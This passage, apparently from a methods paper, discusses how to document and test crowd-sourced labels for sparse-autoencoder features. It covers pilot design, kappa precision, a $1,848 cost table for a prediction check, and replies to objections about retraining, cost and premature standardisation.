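The pilot shows how much the wording of the instructions matters. Suppose that for 10 of the 50 features, the two sets of instructions lead to different conclusions about whether the feature has several meanings. If annotators find more meanings with the second set in nine of those ten cases, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. A split of seven to three could easily be chance. The researchers should choose the instructions whose labels predict activations better, not those that produce higher agreement. If the two sets lead to very different results, the final paper should include both.

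New workers do the relabelling because the original ones might recognise their own phrases on the list. The new workers' answers also provide the main agreement figure. Klie and colleagues estimate that measuring a kappa of 0.8 to within 0.05 takes about 500 items. Agreement on features is often lower, which makes it harder to measure precisely. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, a kappa of 0.4 from 500 features would have a margin of error of about 0.08.

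The price of the prediction check is based on the 2025 version of the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues, where each 15-image task cost $0.06, including a $0.01 platform fee, or $0.004 per judgement. If two workers judge each of 90 images, checking one label costs 90 × 2 × $0.004, or $0.72, and checking 500 labels costs $360.

The other figures in the table use the same hourly pay of about $12 and the same 20% fee. The times per label are assumptions.

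| Stage | Answers | Time per answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot labels | 200 | 3 minutes | $144 |
| Prediction check for the pilot, one label per feature from each set | 18,000 | 1 second | $72 |
| Free labelling | 1,000 | 3 minutes | $720 |
| Merging | 1,000 descriptions, read by two researchers | 30 seconds | About 17 hours of researchers' time |
| Relabelling | 1,000 | 2 minutes | $480 |
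| Prediction check | 90,000 | 1 second | $360 |
| Shuffled labels for 100 features | 18,000 | 1 second | $72 |

The total is $1,848 plus the researchers' time. The "depictions" baseline adds nothing to the bill, since correlation gives such a label no credit.

The $360 cost is based on people judging an image in about a second. If the features came from a language model and each passage took ten seconds to read, the same check would cost $3,600. The cost also depends on a model such as SigLIP being able to pick out the most informative images, which is harder when the label is unusual. Finally, the $360 covers only one label per feature. If the two workers in the relabelling stage chose different labels for a quarter of the features, testing both would add $90.

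At this price, the score for any single label is rough. Oikarinen and colleagues expected a typical estimate to be off by about 16% using human answers alone, or 12% when they combined the answers with SigLIP's predictions. A true correlation of 0.30 might therefore come out as 0.25 or 0.35. These figures may be optimistic, because they tested the method on only five neurons, all with clear concepts. The later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations*, found more worker errors and reported expected estimation errors of 25% and 20%, despite using three times as many judgements per label. The $360 check is good enough to compare large groups of features and to find labels that fail badly, but it can't reliably rank two labels with similar scores. Using as many judgements as the later study would raise the cost to $1,080.

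### Objections to a standard

One objection is that feature labels go out of date when an SAE is retrained. Researchers often retrain SAEs, and McCann cites two studies in which nominally identical training runs produced different sets of features. A label for feature 2,317 of one dictionary therefore gives no information about feature 2,317 of the next. Spending months labelling every feature in a dictionary that will soon be replaced would be wasteful.

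This is a good reason to label a random sample instead of every feature, but good records are still worth keeping. Neurons in a released model don't change, so their labels still apply. Some of the data also remains useful after an SAE is retrained. Whether an image shows a striped belly doesn't depend on the dictionary, so researchers can compare the judgements from the prediction check with the activations of new features. Coverage would be uneven, because the images were chosen to test the old features. Researchers can also reuse the list of labels and the instructions if these were saved.

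Time and money are a more serious problem, particularly for small groups. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet always takes time, and Mei and colleagues acknowledge that teams in a fast-moving field may reasonably put speed first. Crowd workers are also cheaper than experts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that having experts annotate and check just 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, though each task involved 26 categories. A feature dataset that needs radiologists could cost many times the $1,848 above.

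The requirements should therefore depend on the claim. Someone who describes ten features in a case study can publish the examples and instructions in an afternoon. A paper that ranks labelling methods, or concludes that most features in a network are interpretable, should also include the prediction test and the baselines. If the full test is too expensive, testing a random sample of 100 labels costs $72.

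The third objection is that a standard could settle too early what counts as a feature's meaning. The proposed prediction test scores a label by how well it matches the inputs that activate the feature. An accurate label for a feature's effects, such as "say a capital", could therefore fail the test. If reviewers demanded a minimum score, researchers would have a reason to avoid such labels and choose features that respond to obvious things.

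This risk is real, and it is the best argument for standardising the records but leaving the method open. Researchers who define features by their effects can replace the test with one that compares normal and altered outputs, as long as they say so. Gebru and colleagues likewise expected their datasheet questions to change with use and vary between fields. The standard should also have no pass mark. Klie and colleagues advise against the popular cutoffs for interpreting kappa because those cutoffs are arbitrary, and any cutoff for feature labels would have even less evidence behind it.

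### If only three items are affordable

A group that can record only three items should keep the examples shown, the full instructions and each annotator's separate answers. These are easy to save during the project and often impossible to reconstruct afterwards. For example, nobody can work out two years later which 20 images an annotator saw, or tell from a file of majority answers that one person wrote "Korean text".

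The most serious omission is the prediction test, because it is the only one of the nine items that directly measures whether the labels describe the features. Anyone with access to the network, the dictionary and the labels can run it later, but until someone does, readers should treat the labels as untested descriptions of the examples the annotators saw.
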